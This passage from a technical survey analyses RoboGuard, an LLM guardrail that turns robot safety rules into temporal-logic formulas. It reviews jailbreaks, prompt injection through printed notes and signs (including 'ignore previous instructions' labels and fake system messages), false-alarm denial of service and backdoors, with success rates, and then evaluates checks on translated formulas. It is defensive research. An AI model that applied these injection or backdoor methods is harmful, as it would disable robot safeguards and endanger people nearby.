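Yeke, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in more detail how they adapted the guardrail for *RoboJailBench*. They used the default rules from RoboGuard's published code, had an image-reading model build a map from a single picture of each scene, and added functions for picking up and placing objects. They also patched the software so that syntax errors in the generated LTL wouldn't crash it, but they don't explain what the patches do with a formula the software can't read. If the patches drop the formula, the robot continues without the prohibition it expressed.

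Yeke and colleagues tested four attacks on Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, using 590 scenes from six collections. In the unguarded tests, the model only had to accept or reject each request. RoboPAIR succeeded 332 times without a guardrail and 212 times with RoboGuard, or 64 percent as often. BadRobot's harmless rewording succeeded 444 times both with and without RoboGuard. Yeke and colleagues counted a success against the guarded system only if the same attack had also worked without the guardrail, so RoboGuard blocked none of the 444.

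Missing rules can't explain all of these failures. In the physical-safety part of the testers' own collection, where the rule against harming people should apply, RoboGuard let through all 30 reworded requests and 11 of the 25 RoboPAIR attacks that had worked without it.

Yeke and colleagues point out that words such as "boiling" or "violently" can disappear when the planner turns an instruction into function calls. In one of their paired examples, the benign request is to hand over an object with minimal grip force, and the harmful one is to use excessive force. If the robot's functions have no setting for force, both requests probably become the same sequence of calls, and no formula could then block one and allow the other. RoboGuard accepted all the benign requests in all six collections.

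An expert in LTL could separate the causes by hand-writing a formula from the same rules, functions and map. If that formula blocked an attack that the translator's formula had let through, the translation caused the failure, but if it also let the attack through, a better translator wouldn't have helped. None of the three groups reports such a test.

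## Can an attacker put text in front of the translating model?

RoboGuard's design keeps the user's prompt away from the translator, but the translator reads other text. Some of that text describes places where a stranger could enter and put up a sign. The table lists everything that shapes a formula and who could change it.

| Input | Where it comes from | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions and safety rules | A configuration that the designer writes before the robot starts | The designer, and anyone else who can edit the file |
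| Function descriptions and an explanation of the map format | The same configuration | The same people, and whoever maintains the planner's functions |
| Starting map, if there is one | Satellite images, drone maps or an earlier mission | Whoever supplies the map |
| Object names | A detector that compares the camera image with a list of labels | Whoever writes the list, and anyone who can move, hide or disguise an object |
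| Regions and paths | The starting map and the laser scanner | The map's supplier, anyone who can block a path, and anyone with access to the robot's internal messages |
| Notes about objects and places, if the designer passes them on | An image-reading model | Anyone who can put writing in front of the camera, and the planner, which chooses some of the questions |
| The language model itself | A provider such as OpenAI | The provider, and anyone who fine-tunes the model |

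Ravichandran and colleagues say that protecting the map requires safeguards on the robot's perception, which they leave to future work.

### False facts and hidden instructions

In the made-up scene from earlier, `person_1` is in the lab. An attacker who wants the robot to enter the lab could try to get either of two messages onto the map. One is the *false fact* that `person_1` is a mannequin. If the translator accepts this, `G(!goto(lab))` appears unnecessary, and a formula without it is correct for the scene on the map but not for the real scene. The other message is an instruction to leave the lab out of the constraints. This is a *hidden instruction*, the usual form of prompt injection. A translator that follows it omits the constraint even though the map still correctly lists a person in the lab.

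The two differ in whether they would fool an expert in LTL who was given the same map. The expert would also be fooled by the mannequin, but would ignore the instruction and write the constraint. In the probability bound for the whole system, a false fact therefore raises the chance of a wrong world model. A hidden instruction raises the chance of an insufficient formula, and a better translator helps only with this second problem.

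Real notices often mix claims and orders. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a hospital robot that is taking medicine to Nurse Station 101 when its camera reads a printed notice saying that the station is closed and that all packages should go to Station 103. The notice combines a claim about the closure with an order to redirect packages, and it could be genuine, malicious or out of date.

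A translator can't defend against an attacker's text by ignoring all writing, because a high-voltage sign may be the only evidence that a room is dangerous. RoboGuard's test prompts include requests to drive past warning signs into a hazardous area. The translator can forbid entry only if something on the map shows the danger.

### From a sheet of paper to the prompt

Suppose someone tapes a sheet of paper to the lab door, with a sentence on it about the mannequin. The RoboGuard team's Jackal used the mapping method from SPINE. As Ravichandran and colleagues describe that method, the image of the door goes through these steps:

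1. The camera records the door and the paper.
2. GroundingDino, an object detector, searches the image for items on a list of labels, such as "door", "person" and "sign". It does this about five times a second.
3. Tracking software combines repeated detections into one object and estimates its position.
4. The mapper adds the object to the graph, perhaps as `sign_1`, and connects it to a region from which the robot can see it.
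5. Software writes the graph out as text, which goes into the language model's prompt.

The sentence on the paper is lost at the second step because the detector only looks for the labels on its list. At most, the translator receives the information that there is a sign near the hall. This fixed vocabulary doesn't stop every false fact, though. A person behind a screen gets no label, and an object that looks like something else may get the wrong one. Writing on an object might even help disguise it. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study in which text laid over a picture changed how CLIP, an image-recognition model, classified it. GroundingDino may not have the same weakness.

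SPINE has a second route from the camera to the map. About once a second, an image-reading model called LLaVA writes a free-form description of what the robot sees. If the description repeats the text on the paper, that text can end up on the map as a note. RoboGuard as published doesn't seem to pass such notes to the translator, but a designer might want to, because a description would help the translator determine which rules apply to an object.

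A list of labels is also fixed only if access to it is restricted. If RoboGuard's planner can use `set_labels`, which accepts any text, a manipulated planner could add a whole sentence to the list. If the detector matched that sentence to something in view, the sentence might become the object's name, and a user would have a way to get text to the translator.

### How often robots obey text they find

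Samarakoon and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence because the models they tested include GPT-4o, which RoboGuard uses as its translator. They put a printed note on a table with three colored baskets and some plastic fruit and vegetables, and photographed it from above. Each model had to choose which item a robot arm should pick up and where to put it. The correct answer was always to put a fruit in the blue basket. The researchers ran 1,800 attacks on each model, using 20 notes, three table layouts, three commands and ten repetitions. The attacks succeeded in 27.0 percent of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 percent with Qwen3-VL-32B. The test used only photographs, and no robot carried out the plans.

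Spelling out the rule didn't protect the models. The notes' success rate rose from 19.2 to 31.8 percent with GPT-4o and from 21.3 to 41.2 percent with Gemini when the command stated the full sorting rule instead of saying only to put a fruit in the blue basket. Some of the notes proposed a different sorting rule, and others were disguised as system updates or safety notices. Notes presented as authoritative worked on all three models. These results are discouraging for a translating model, whose prompt also consists of explicit rules followed by a description of a scene.

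In 99.9 percent of the successful attacks, the model's explanation of its decision referred to the note. RoboGuard's translator explains only the constraints it writes, so if a note caused it to omit one, the output would probably contain no explanation that could reveal the injection.

In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) tested a simulated wheeled robot built on ROS 2, a widely used framework that passes messages between a robot's programs. The robot reads a text label and drives to zone A or zone B. Dorzhiev tested three altered labels meant to send it to zone B instead of zone A. One contained a command to ignore previous instructions, one imitated a system message on a new line, and one imitated the markers that separate parts of a model's prompt. The table shows how often each label succeeded, as a percentage of 100 runs.

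| Model | Ignore instructions | Imitation system message | Imitation markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99 | 93 | 61 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Two of the models ignored one wording every time and obeyed the other two every time, so a model that resists one attack may still follow another. But the figures cover only three sentences, not injection in general, and at temperature zero a hundred runs of the same sentence are close to a single test. The task also made the attack easier, because the robot took its legitimate orders from the same label. The model had little basis for following one half of the label and not the other, whereas a translator receives its rules separately from the map.

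In a smaller test, Dorzhiev converted the three attacks to speech and had a speech-recognition model transcribe them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash obeyed in 89 of 90 runs, even though the transcription had destroyed the imitation markers. In all 90 runs of another test, false laser readings made the robot turn or stop for obstacles that weren't there.

Those laser readings give the controller false facts, and a good controller should turn away from a reported obstacle. Faking them also requires the ability to send messages inside the robot's software, and Dorzhiev points out that an attacker who can do that could command the wheels directly. Doing so would bypass RoboGuard's formula.

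Text injected into one robot's observations can also affect what its teammates do. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) found this in a simulated kitchen where a single GPT-4o-mini call reads every robot's observations and chooses an action for each. The attacks told the robots to break a mug and an egg, or to shut a knife in the microwave. Giving each robot its own call reduced the effect on teammates but didn't remove it. The study had only five runs per attack condition. The paper treats its success rates as an upper bound because the researchers inserted the text directly into the observations instead of having a camera read it.

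RoboGuard's translator has a similar weakness even with one robot, because it reads the whole map and writes the constraints for every rule in a single call. A note attached to a chair could influence the constraint about a person across the building. If several robots shared a map that included such notes, one robot could pass the text to the others' translators.

Text in the surroundings can also do damage that no safety formula would prevent. Chepuri and Srivastava tried to divert planners from their assigned task without causing physical harm, for instance by changing a delivery address. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B followed the injected change in 109 of 240 trials. Most such plans would probably satisfy RoboGuard's formulas, because driving to the wrong nurse station isn't dangerous in itself.

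### How far these results apply to a translator

No published experiment seems to have tested hostile text on a guardrail model that writes formulas. All the attacks in the RoboGuard paper go through the planner's prompt, and Chepuri and Srivastava leave tests with RoboGuard to future work. The results for planners are therefore the closest evidence available.

The translator very likely shares the planner's underlying weakness, because both are the same kind of model, and in RoboGuard they are the same model. The translator reads trusted rules and untrusted descriptions in one prompt. It is also instructed to draw conclusions from meaningful names on the map, so it can't do its job without relying on the map's text.

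The success rates are much less likely to carry over to a translator. "Go to zone B" is a normal instruction for a planner, but a translator has to return constraints, and that sentence doesn't specify any. To get a harmful plan approved, an attacker has to make the translator omit or weaken every constraint that forbids the plan. A message could target one constraint, but the attacker would have to know or guess what the translator would otherwise have written. None of these studies tested the two current models that Schön and colleagues used for translation, and those may be harder to mislead.

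Text on the map is in one respect more dangerous than a jailbreak, because it reaches both the planner and the translator, while a jailbreak reaches only the planner. One note could lead the planner to propose a harmful visit to the lab, and lead the translator to treat the lab as harmless and write a formula that permits the visit.

This would be fairly easy to test, since it requires neither a planner nor a robot. Researchers could take the maps from the RoboGuard experiments, add a hostile note to one object, and count the constraints missing from the resulting formula compared with the one for the original map. They would also need a harmless note as a control, like the "Have a nice day!" note in the sorting experiment.

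### False alarms that stop the robot

An attacker who only wants to stop the robot has an easier job, because a single needless prohibition can be enough. For example, a sign reporting a chemical spill in the store gives the translator a good reason to write `G(!goto(store))`. If the report is false, the formula is still a correct translation of it, so even a perfect translator would write it.

Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, measured how well false alarms work on planners that listen to their surroundings. They simulated a home robot with a task such as fetching a baby's bottle. Four models received a picture of the room and a transcript from the robot's microphone, into which the researchers had inserted a short warning. The most effective of the 15 warnings they tried, which told the robot to stop immediately, halted it in 33.9 percent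 of single-warning trials, averaged over the four models and seven versions of the system prompt. Most of those prompts tried to defend against the attack. In the worst case, during longer conversations, false warnings stopped the robot 98.3 percent of the time.

Two different warnings were at least twice as effective as one warning repeated. Steinberg and Gal conclude that the models treat different warnings as independent confirmation of an emergency. If a translating model does the same, two signs with different wording would be more persuasive than two copies of the same sign.

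Warnings about specific hazards succeeded less often. A report of a child approaching stopped the robot in 2.0 percent of trials, and a report of an overheating motor did so in 10.9 percent. Steinberg and Gal attribute the difference to the model being able to look for the child in the picture but not see inside the motor. That can't fully explain the results, because a gas leak is also invisible and the warning about one succeeded only 3.8 percent of the time. If pictures do help a model check warnings, RoboGuard's translator is at a disadvantage because it receives none.

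Some of the defensive prompts told the models to treat all audio as unreliable or to look for visual evidence. Every prompt that made the attacks less effective also made the robot respond less to real hazards. When the robot no longer stopped outright, it often wasted time in other ways, such as repeatedly acknowledging the warning or alerting people. Designers of a translator face a similar tradeoff, because an instruction to doubt warnings on the map would also apply to the true ones.

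The problem doesn't seem to come from safety training, at least in Qwen3-VL-32B. When Steinberg and Gal removed that training, the attack success rate changed by only 0.7 percentage points.

False alarms can also lead to deaths, since a disaster-response robot that stays out of a room because of a fake hazard sign won't find the people inside.

### Changing the rules or the model

An attacker who can edit the designer's configuration doesn't need to hide an instruction in the scene, because the translator is supposed to follow the configuration. Changing "people" to "staff" in a rule would leave visitors unprotected. If the attacker deleted the line explaining that `inspect` drives the robot to the object, the translator might not forbid inspecting a desk in an occupied room. RoboGuard's published design doesn't include a check of these files against an approved copy.

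However, someone with that much access could probably disable the checker too, so the translator adds little to the danger from an intruder. An honest mistake may be more likely. If a technician loaded the construction assistant's rules, which don't mention hazardous areas, onto an office robot, RoboGuard would enforce them as reliably as the correct ones.

The model itself could contain a *backdoor*, a behavior that someone trained into it and that appears only in response to a particular trigger. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* describes attacks on planners in which a harmless-looking command or something in the surroundings triggers a harmful sequence of actions. Steinberg and Gal cite a family of backdoor attacks called BALD that made robots act dangerously almost 100 percent of the time, for example by accelerating toward obstacles.

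Those backdoors were in planners, but the same technique could presumably work on a translator. The trigger might be an unusual object name that causes the model to leave out constraints involving people. Isolating the translator from the user wouldn't help, because the trigger would arrive with the map, and testing on maps without that object wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

To plant a backdoor, an attacker has to influence the model's training. That is probably hard with a large commercial model and easier with a small one that a robot maker fine-tunes on outside data. Ravichandran and colleagues suggest a step toward the second case by proposing distillation, which trains one model on another's output, to improve safety reasoning on larger maps and rule sets.

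A model can also change without an attacker. SPINE runs on the robot except for its language model, which it reaches over the internet, so the provider decides which models remain available. Nagaraja and colleagues had to use GPT-4o-mini because OpenAI had withdrawn the models their robot system originally used. A withdrawal is obvious because requests to the old model fail. But if a provider changes a model and keeps its name, the translator may start writing different formulas while the rules, the checking software and the theorem all stay the same. Attack success rates measured on the earlier version would then be weak evidence about the robot now in use.

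## Can a wrong formula be caught before it is enforced?

RoboGuard enforces the translator's formula as soon as it arrives. A designer could add a check before enforcement, and researchers have built several, mostly for computer programs and cloud services. The simplest checks examine only the formula. Stronger ones compare it with the English rule. They rely on another language model's judgment because conventional software can't interpret a rule like "do not harm anyone".

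Formal verification can't replace comparing a specification with its English description. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Their test set contains 182 program contracts that don't match their English descriptions, and all 182 pass verification.

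### What software can find in the formula alone

Conventional software can run the following tests without a language model. Most of the examples come from the made-up scene with a person in the lab.

| Test | The formula fails if | Example of an error it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | The parser can't read it | An unclosed bracket |
| Names | It names a command, place or object the robot doesn't have | `construction_1` instead of `construction_area_1` |
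| Contradiction | No plan satisfies it | `G(!goto(store)) & F(goto(store))` |
| Triviality | Every plan satisfies it | `G(!(goto(lab) & goto(workshop)))` |
| Standing still | A robot that does nothing violates it | `F(goto(lab))` |

The software tests for a contradiction by searching the automaton for a path from the starting state to an accepting one. It tests for triviality by negating the formula and running the same search, since every plan satisfies the original formula if none satisfies its negation.

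The triviality test is easy to get wrong. The software has to check the formula only against plans with one command per step. Otherwise, a formula that just rules out going to the lab and the workshop in the same step will pass, even though it forbids no possible plan. The software also has to test each constraint separately, because a single useful constraint makes the whole conjunction non-trivial.

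The standing-still test works only if none of the designer's rules require the robot to act. It also misses the reversed constraint `G(goto(lab))`, because a robot that does nothing satisfies it. Software can detect that error by listing the individual commands the formula allows, since the list would contain only `goto(lab)`.

None of these tests detects a missing constraint or an unnecessary one. The formula that forbade turning off the oven would pass them all, because it is well formed, uses real names, allows some plans and excludes others, and is satisfied by a robot that stands still.

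### Looking for gaps in coverage

Software can find an omission only by comparing the formula with something else. A designer could use the formula and the map to search, as an attacker with both would, for allowed commands that bring the robot to a person. This search would have found `inspect(desk_1)` in the made-up scene and the bench beside the pedestrian in the road-sign example.

The search program requires a description of where each command takes the robot, and it covers only the hazards the designer listed beforehand. The program could just as well write the constraints for those hazards itself.

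A broader check would require the translator to give a verdict on every pair of rule and map object, even when the verdict is "does not apply". Software could then detect any missing verdict. With 3 rules and 30 objects, the list would have 90 verdicts, and it would at least include any person the translator had wrongly marked "does not apply". But software can't check whether that verdict is correct.

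### Translating the formula back into English

The simplest way to check a formula's meaning is to show a model the rule and the formula and ask whether they match. Amster and colleagues argue that this biases the answer, because a model that has just read "sort a list" is more likely to interpret the specification as describing sorting. Their tool, also called claimcheck, divides the work between two models. One sees only the formal statement and describes in English what it guarantees. The other compares that description with the requirement without seeing the formal statement.

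In one example, the requirement was to remove the front element of an array, but the contract specified removing the last. The first model's description mentioned "all elements except the last one", and the second model detected the mismatch.

This method should work well on reversed polarity, confused actions and harmful demands, because each of these puts something strange into the description. A judge that reads "the robot must never turn off the oven" has a good chance of flagging it as a rule that doesn't protect anyone. An omission is harder to detect because it adds nothing to the description. To detect that the lab is missing from a list of forbidden rooms, the judge has to use the map to ground the rule itself, which is the step the translator got wrong.

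Amster and colleagues tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs, each containing a requirement and a formal statement. The statements were in four formal languages, none of them a temporal logic. In a third of the pairs, the formal statement had been rewritten without changing its meaning, so a judge can't score well just by detecting edits. The score is the average of the share of faithful pairs accepted and the share of defective pairs rejected. claimcheck scored 87.9 to 93.1 percent, depending on the language. A single model that saw both the requirement and the formal statement, and had the same advice about mismatches, scored 83.0 to 88.9 percent.

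A guardrail depends more on the share of defective pairs it rejects, and claimcheck had no clear advantage there. It rejected 88.4 percent of defective statements in the language Lean, while the single model rejected 95.9 percent. Most of claimcheck's lead came from accepting more of the correct statements. Within the two-model design, letting the describing model see the requirement lowered the share of defects caught by 6.0 to 8.8 points. But a stronger judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, did about as well in a single call as in a version of the two-step process.

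### Voting among several translations

Another approach is to have the model translate the rule many times, group the equivalent formulas using a solver (a program that decides logical questions), and keep the meaning shared by the largest group. This removes random mistakes but keeps any mistake the model makes often. In the list-position task, for example, the most common specification was wrong.

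Shared mistakes are fairly common. When Dai and colleagues compared pairs of wrong specifications for the same programming task, about 25 percent of the pairs on an easier benchmark and 10 percent on a harder one had the same wrong meaning. To make such matches less likely, they have the model write the specification in two artificial notations. Software builds these notations from fragments of the model's earlier attempts, so that each attempt has a different structure in each notation. The software accepts a specification only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent.

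With the two notations, the share of wrong pairs with the same meaning fell to 22 percent on the easier benchmark and 6 percent on the harder one. On the easier benchmark, this method accepted a specification for only 30 percent of tasks, compared with 73 percent for voting. The model's initial attempts included a correct specification for only 39 percent of tasks, so voting must have accepted many wrong ones. Depending on the model, 52 to 81 percent of the specifications accepted with the two notations were correct, compared with 42 to 70 percent of those accepted by voting.

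### Abstaining when the translation looks doubtful

*Selective conformal prediction* uses signals like these to decide whether to accept a translation, and it comes with a bound on the error rate. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, apply it to temporal logic. Each translation gets a suspicion score between 0 and 1:

score = ½ (mismatch + disagreement)

The *mismatch* is a judge model's measure of how much the formula's back-translation differs from the original instruction. The *disagreement* is the share of five repeated translations that fall outside the largest group of equivalent formulas. In one test set, 77.8 percent of translations were wrong when the repeats disagreed, but 37.5 percent were wrong even when they agreed. Back-translation caught some of the errors made when the repeats agreed.

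The designer then collects *n* examples with known correct formulas and chooses the highest acceptance threshold for which

(W + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where *W* is the number of wrong translations that the threshold would accept and α is the risk budget. With 200 examples and a budget of 10 percent, *W* can be at most 19. The added 1 allows for the next input, whose correct formula nobody knows. If that input is *exchangeable* with the examples, which roughly means that it could just as well have been one of them, the chance of accepting a wrong formula is at most α on average. If no threshold meets the condition, the system accepts nothing.

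This guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because α is a share of all inputs, including rejected ones. With α set to 10 percent, the method accepted 34.7 percent of instructions in signal temporal logic. If wrong formulas reached that limit, they made up about 29 percent of those accepted. In LTL, the method accepted nothing at the same setting, because the translating model, GPT-5.2, got more than half of the instructions wrong. Some errors in these tests reflect ambiguity, since the benchmark pairs 114 instructions with conflicting reference formulas.

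A designer would probably want a much smaller budget for a robot near people. A budget of 0.1 percent requires at least 999 examples, and with exactly 999 the threshold can't accept any wrong ones. RoboGuard's rules stay the same while its map changes, so each example would have to pair a scene with a formula written by an expert.

### Ordering candidates by strength

An *entailment graph* is a way to choose among several translations without a vote. A solver sorts the candidate formulas by strength, and a model then judges the differences between them. Acar and Goldweber developed the method for cloud services, but it should also work for LTL, because software can decide whether one LTL formula implies another.

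Suppose the translator has produced five candidate formulas for the rule "keep away from people". The person and the desk are in the lab, and nobody is in the store.

| Candidate | Commands it forbids |
|---|---|
| A | `goto(lab)`, `inspect(desk_1)`, `inspect(person_1)`, `goto(store)` |
| B | `goto(lab)`, `inspect(desk_1)`, `inspect(person_1)` |
| C | `goto(lab)`, `inspect(person_1)` |
| D | `goto(lab)`, `inspect(desk_1)` |
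| E | `goto(lab)` |

The algorithm looks for the weakest candidate that is still sufficient, since that one keeps people safe and leaves the robot the most freedom.

1. The solver compares every pair of candidates and merges any that are equivalent. One formula is stronger than another if it allows only some of the plans that the other allows. A is therefore stronger than B, B is stronger than C and D, and both of those are stronger than E. Neither C nor D is stronger than the other.
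2. The model judges whether every plan that A allows obeys the rule. It does, so the search starts at A.
3. The solver computes the gap between A and B, which is the formula `B & !A`. It describes the plans that B allows and A forbids, here those that visit the store and use none of B's forbidden commands. The model judges whether all of these plans obey the rule on this map. They do, so the search moves to B.
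4. The gap between B and C contains plans that inspect the desk. `inspect` would drive the robot into the lab, so the model answers no and the search doesn't move to C.
5. The gap between B and D contains plans that inspect the person, so the answer is again no.
6. The search ends with B.

The full algorithm also tests longer jumps, such as A to E, but they change nothing here. It can end with several candidates, and any of them is safe to enforce.

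The proof uses the fact that every plan B allows is either one that A also allows or one in the gap:

*L*(B) = *L*(A) ∪ *L*(B & !A)

If both sets on the right contain only plans that obey the rule, so does *L*(B). The same argument covers every later step, but it requires that the model never answer yes when the correct answer is no. Wrongly answering no is harmless to people. If the model had answered no about the store, the search would have stopped at A and the robot would only have lost access to the store.

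Safety doesn't depend on the quality of the candidates either. If none of them had forbidden `goto(lab)`, a reliable model would have rejected them all, and the search would have reported that it found no sufficient formula.

A second search runs in the opposite direction and finds the strongest candidates that the rule implies. If the two searches end at formulas with different meanings, the difference describes the cases the rule may leave open. For example, one cloud rule requires all methods in a service to have logging enabled. The largest group of equivalent candidates, four of the ten, accepted a service with no methods, while a group of three required at least one. The vote selected the larger group, but the stricter reading was correct, and the downward search selected it. The two searches differed only on whether to accept a service with no methods, which a designer could settle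 by answering one question.

### How well the graph worked

Acar and Goldweber tested the method on 64 cloud security properties, with no robots or maps. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten candidates for each property and judged the gaps, five times each, and the search moved on only if most of the answers were yes. For 44 properties, all the candidates were equivalent. For the other 20, an expert judged the choices against the results of real deployments:

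| Method | Correct | Safe but too strict | Unsafe | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-consistency: a model picks the candidate most consistent with the rest | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| The same model judges each candidate as a whole | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The graph was safe in all 20 cases, while self-consistency was unsafe in 10 percent and majority vote in 25 percent. Having no failures in 20 cases is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14 percent. The comparison with whole-formula judgments is more informative because it used the same model and candidates. The model was evidently much better at judging a small difference between two formulas than at judging a formula on its own.

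The software left out the step of the algorithm in which the model checks whether the strongest candidates are sufficient, and treated them as sufficient. When all ten candidates are equivalent, it therefore runs no check, and a mistake they share is not caught.

In a larger test of 152 statements, including deliberately altered rules, this shortcut caused errors. A model flagged 13 of the chosen formulas, and the researchers inspected those by hand. Three were unsafe because the model had wrongly approved a weaker formula. For the other ten, no candidate was sufficient, but the software returned one anyway. Acar and Goldweber count these ten as cases where the search should have returned nothing, which gives 149 safe results out of 152. Counting what the software actually returned gives 139, or 91 percent. Both figures may be too high, because nobody inspected the formulas that the model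 hadn't flagged.

Two of the three wrong approvals involved a setting that encrypts data in transit only if its value is `ENABLED`, in capitals. The model reasoned that the rule didn't specify capitals and approved a formula that also accepted `enabled`, which leaves the encryption off.

To measure how often the model wrongly answers yes, the researchers examined the 30 steps it had approved in the 20 expert-judged cases. A solver could settle 23 of them, and 22 were correct. In the one it got wrong, the model had considered one cloud function at a time and missed that another function broke the rule. It could easily make the same mistake on a map with people in two rooms. One error in 23 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 22 percent.

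A designer who cared only about safety could enforce all ten candidates at once. The combination is sufficient if any one candidate is, and it requires no further judgment from a model. But in the made-up scene, enforcing all ten would close the store for no reason, and candidates that contain demands might contradict each other. The graph is worth using mainly when users need the freedom it preserves.

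### What an attacker could do to each check

All of these results concern unintentional mistakes. No published evaluation of these checks seems to include an attacker, so we have to use the checks' assumptions to judge how well they would resist one.

The solver's tests don't process English, so planted text can't manipulate them. But a formula that omits the lab passes them whether a mistake or a hidden instruction caused the omission.

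Back-translation is partly protected because the describing model needs only the formula and an explanation of the robot's functions. A note in the lab can't reach that model unless the note's text becomes part of an object's name. The judge also needs the map, so if the map lists `person_1` as a mannequin, a good judge will accept that the lab can stay open.

Voting offers little protection, because every sample comes from the same model reading the same map. If a note reliably misleads the translator, most samples will contain the same omission and the vote will confirm it. The disagreement score would then fall, making the attacker's formula look more trustworthy. Using several different models helps only if the note fails to mislead some of them, and Dorzhiev's imitation system message worked on all five models.

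Conformal prediction loses its guarantee when someone chooses the inputs, because a chosen input isn't exchangeable with the examples. Ordinary changes in the inputs can also lead to too many accepted errors. Wang and colleagues set the threshold on instructions of one difficulty level and tested it on another, with a limit of 10 percent on accepted errors. The rate exceeded that limit in four of the six combinations, reaching 15.1 percent in the worst case. It also exceeded the limit in two of the three runs where the difficulty stayed the same.

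Their system has a filter that rejects instructions unlike earlier ones. The filter brought three of the four rates back under 10 percent but left the worst one unchanged. The proof for the filter limits how often it rejects ordinary inputs but doesn't guarantee that it will detect unusual ones. A robot's filter would have to compare maps, and one hostile note might barely change a large map. The filter also helps an attacker who only wants to stop the robot, since strange text on the map could be enough to make the system abstain.

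Unlike the others, the entailment graph would block an unsafe formula even if an attacker controlled all ten candidates, provided that the model judging the gaps is reliable and also checks the strongest candidates. The published software skips the check on the strongest candidates, so a designer would have to add it. The judging model also needs facts about the scene. If it reads that the person is a mannequin, it will approve the step from B to C and give the robot access to the desk in the lab. A designer could withhold free text from this model, but it would then also miss a genuine warning sign and might approve a formula that ignores the hazard.

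### Is there time to check every update?

RoboGuard took 7.59 seconds per episode in the household tests, which is too slow to keep up with the robot's object detector. In practice, a robot can translate and check only when it is about to start a new plan.

The table gives rough estimates of the number of calls and rounds needed for one rule. A round is a set of calls that can run at the same time. The figures for the entailment graph come from the 20 expert-judged cases, in which the downward search needed 2.7 gap judgments on average.

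| Check | Model calls, including translation | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Solver's tests | 1 | 1 |
| Back-translation with claimcheck | 3 | 3 |
| Conformal prediction | about 7 | 3 |
| Majority vote, 30 samples | 30 | 1 |
| Two artificial notations | 30 | 2 |
| Entailment graph | about 24 | about 4 |

If each round took 7.59 seconds, claimcheck would need about 23 seconds and the entailment graph about 30. An inspection robot that plans every few minutes might be able to wait that long, but a robot in a busy corridor probably couldn't, because people would have moved before it had an approved formula. The calls also cost money. The method with two notations used 50,000 to 66,000 tokens per task on the easier benchmark, compared with about 4,300 for one RoboGuard check.

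Robots could save some of this work by reusing the solver's comparisons, which stay valid when the map changes because the order of the candidates in an entailment graph doesn't depend on the scene. But a change to the map can invalidate the model's judgments. If someone walks into the store, the approved step from A to B becomes wrong, although neither formula has changed. A designer could limit repeat judgments to times when the map gains something that matters to a rule, but software can reliably recognize such additions only for types of object the designer has listed, such as people. A model would have to decide whether a new drill or doorway matters, and it could make the same grounding mistake as the translator.

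## How can a robot limit the damage when the translation fails?

A designer who can't be sure of catching every wrong formula can still limit what a wrong formula allows. The simplest way is to have people write and review a few constraints before the robot starts, and have software join them by "and" to whatever the translator produces. If φ_fixed stands for the reviewed constraints and φ_gen for the generated ones, the robot enforces φ_fixed ∧ φ_gen, and

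*L*(φ_fixed ∧ φ_gen) = *L*(φ_fixed) ∩ *L*(φ_gen)

*L*(φ_fixed) ∩ *L*(φ_gen) ⊆ *L*(φ_fixed)

The formula joins the reviewed constraints and the generated formula φ_gen with "and", so it admits only plans that satisfy both. Every plan that passes the check therefore obeys the reviewed constraints, even if an attacker wrote all of φ_gen.

In the made-up scene with a person in the lab and a hazardous workshop, suppose that the reviewed constraints keep the robot out of the lab, while the translator has to supply the constraint for the workshop. A hidden instruction could make the translator omit the workshop, and the robot could then go in, but no instruction to the translator could let the robot into the lab. The reviewed rule would have to be a template that a simple program fills in from the detector's labels, so it would still fail if the detector labeled the person a mannequin.

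The software also has to join the formulas properly. In LTL, `&` binds more tightly than `|`, so if the translator writes `G(!goto(workshop)) | G(!goto(store))` and the software merely pastes it after the fixed part, the result is

`G(!goto(lab)) & G(!goto(workshop)) | G(!goto(store))`

A plan that enters the lab satisfies this formula as long as it avoids the store. Brackets prevent the accident, but hostile output could include its own closing bracket. It is safer to build a separate automaton for each part and require both to accept the plan.

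### A harmful demand that the fixed rules don't cover

The proof limits what the robot may do, but the formula can still require any action that the fixed constraints allow. Suppose those constraints protect only the lab, and the translator writes `F(goto(workshop))`. The joined formula then allows only plans that visit the workshop, and the fixed constraints don't prevent the visit because they don't mention the workshop.

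One harmful demand comes from the tests by Taheri and colleagues, where the translator required the robot to put the carbon monoxide detector on the closet shelf after picking it up. A fixed list of forbidden rooms and tools probably wouldn't cover picking up a detector. The demand could be even worse in a guardrail that checks actions one at a time. The Safety Chip of Yang and colleagues lets an agent end its task only when the automaton is in an accepting state, so a robot that had picked up the detector couldn't finish until it had put the detector on that shelf.

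### Letting the translator only forbid things

A designer can remove this danger by accepting only prohibitions from the translator. The software should test whether the robot could stop after *any* step of a permitted plan without breaking the formula. A formula passes if no path in its automaton leads from a rejecting state back to an accepting one. `G(!goto(lab))` passes because its rejecting state has no way out. The shelf constraint fails because `grab(co_detector)` leads to a rejecting state and putting the detector on the shelf leads back to an accepting one. Testing only whether a robot that stands still satisfies the formula would let the shelf constraint through, because a robot that never touches the detector satisfies it.

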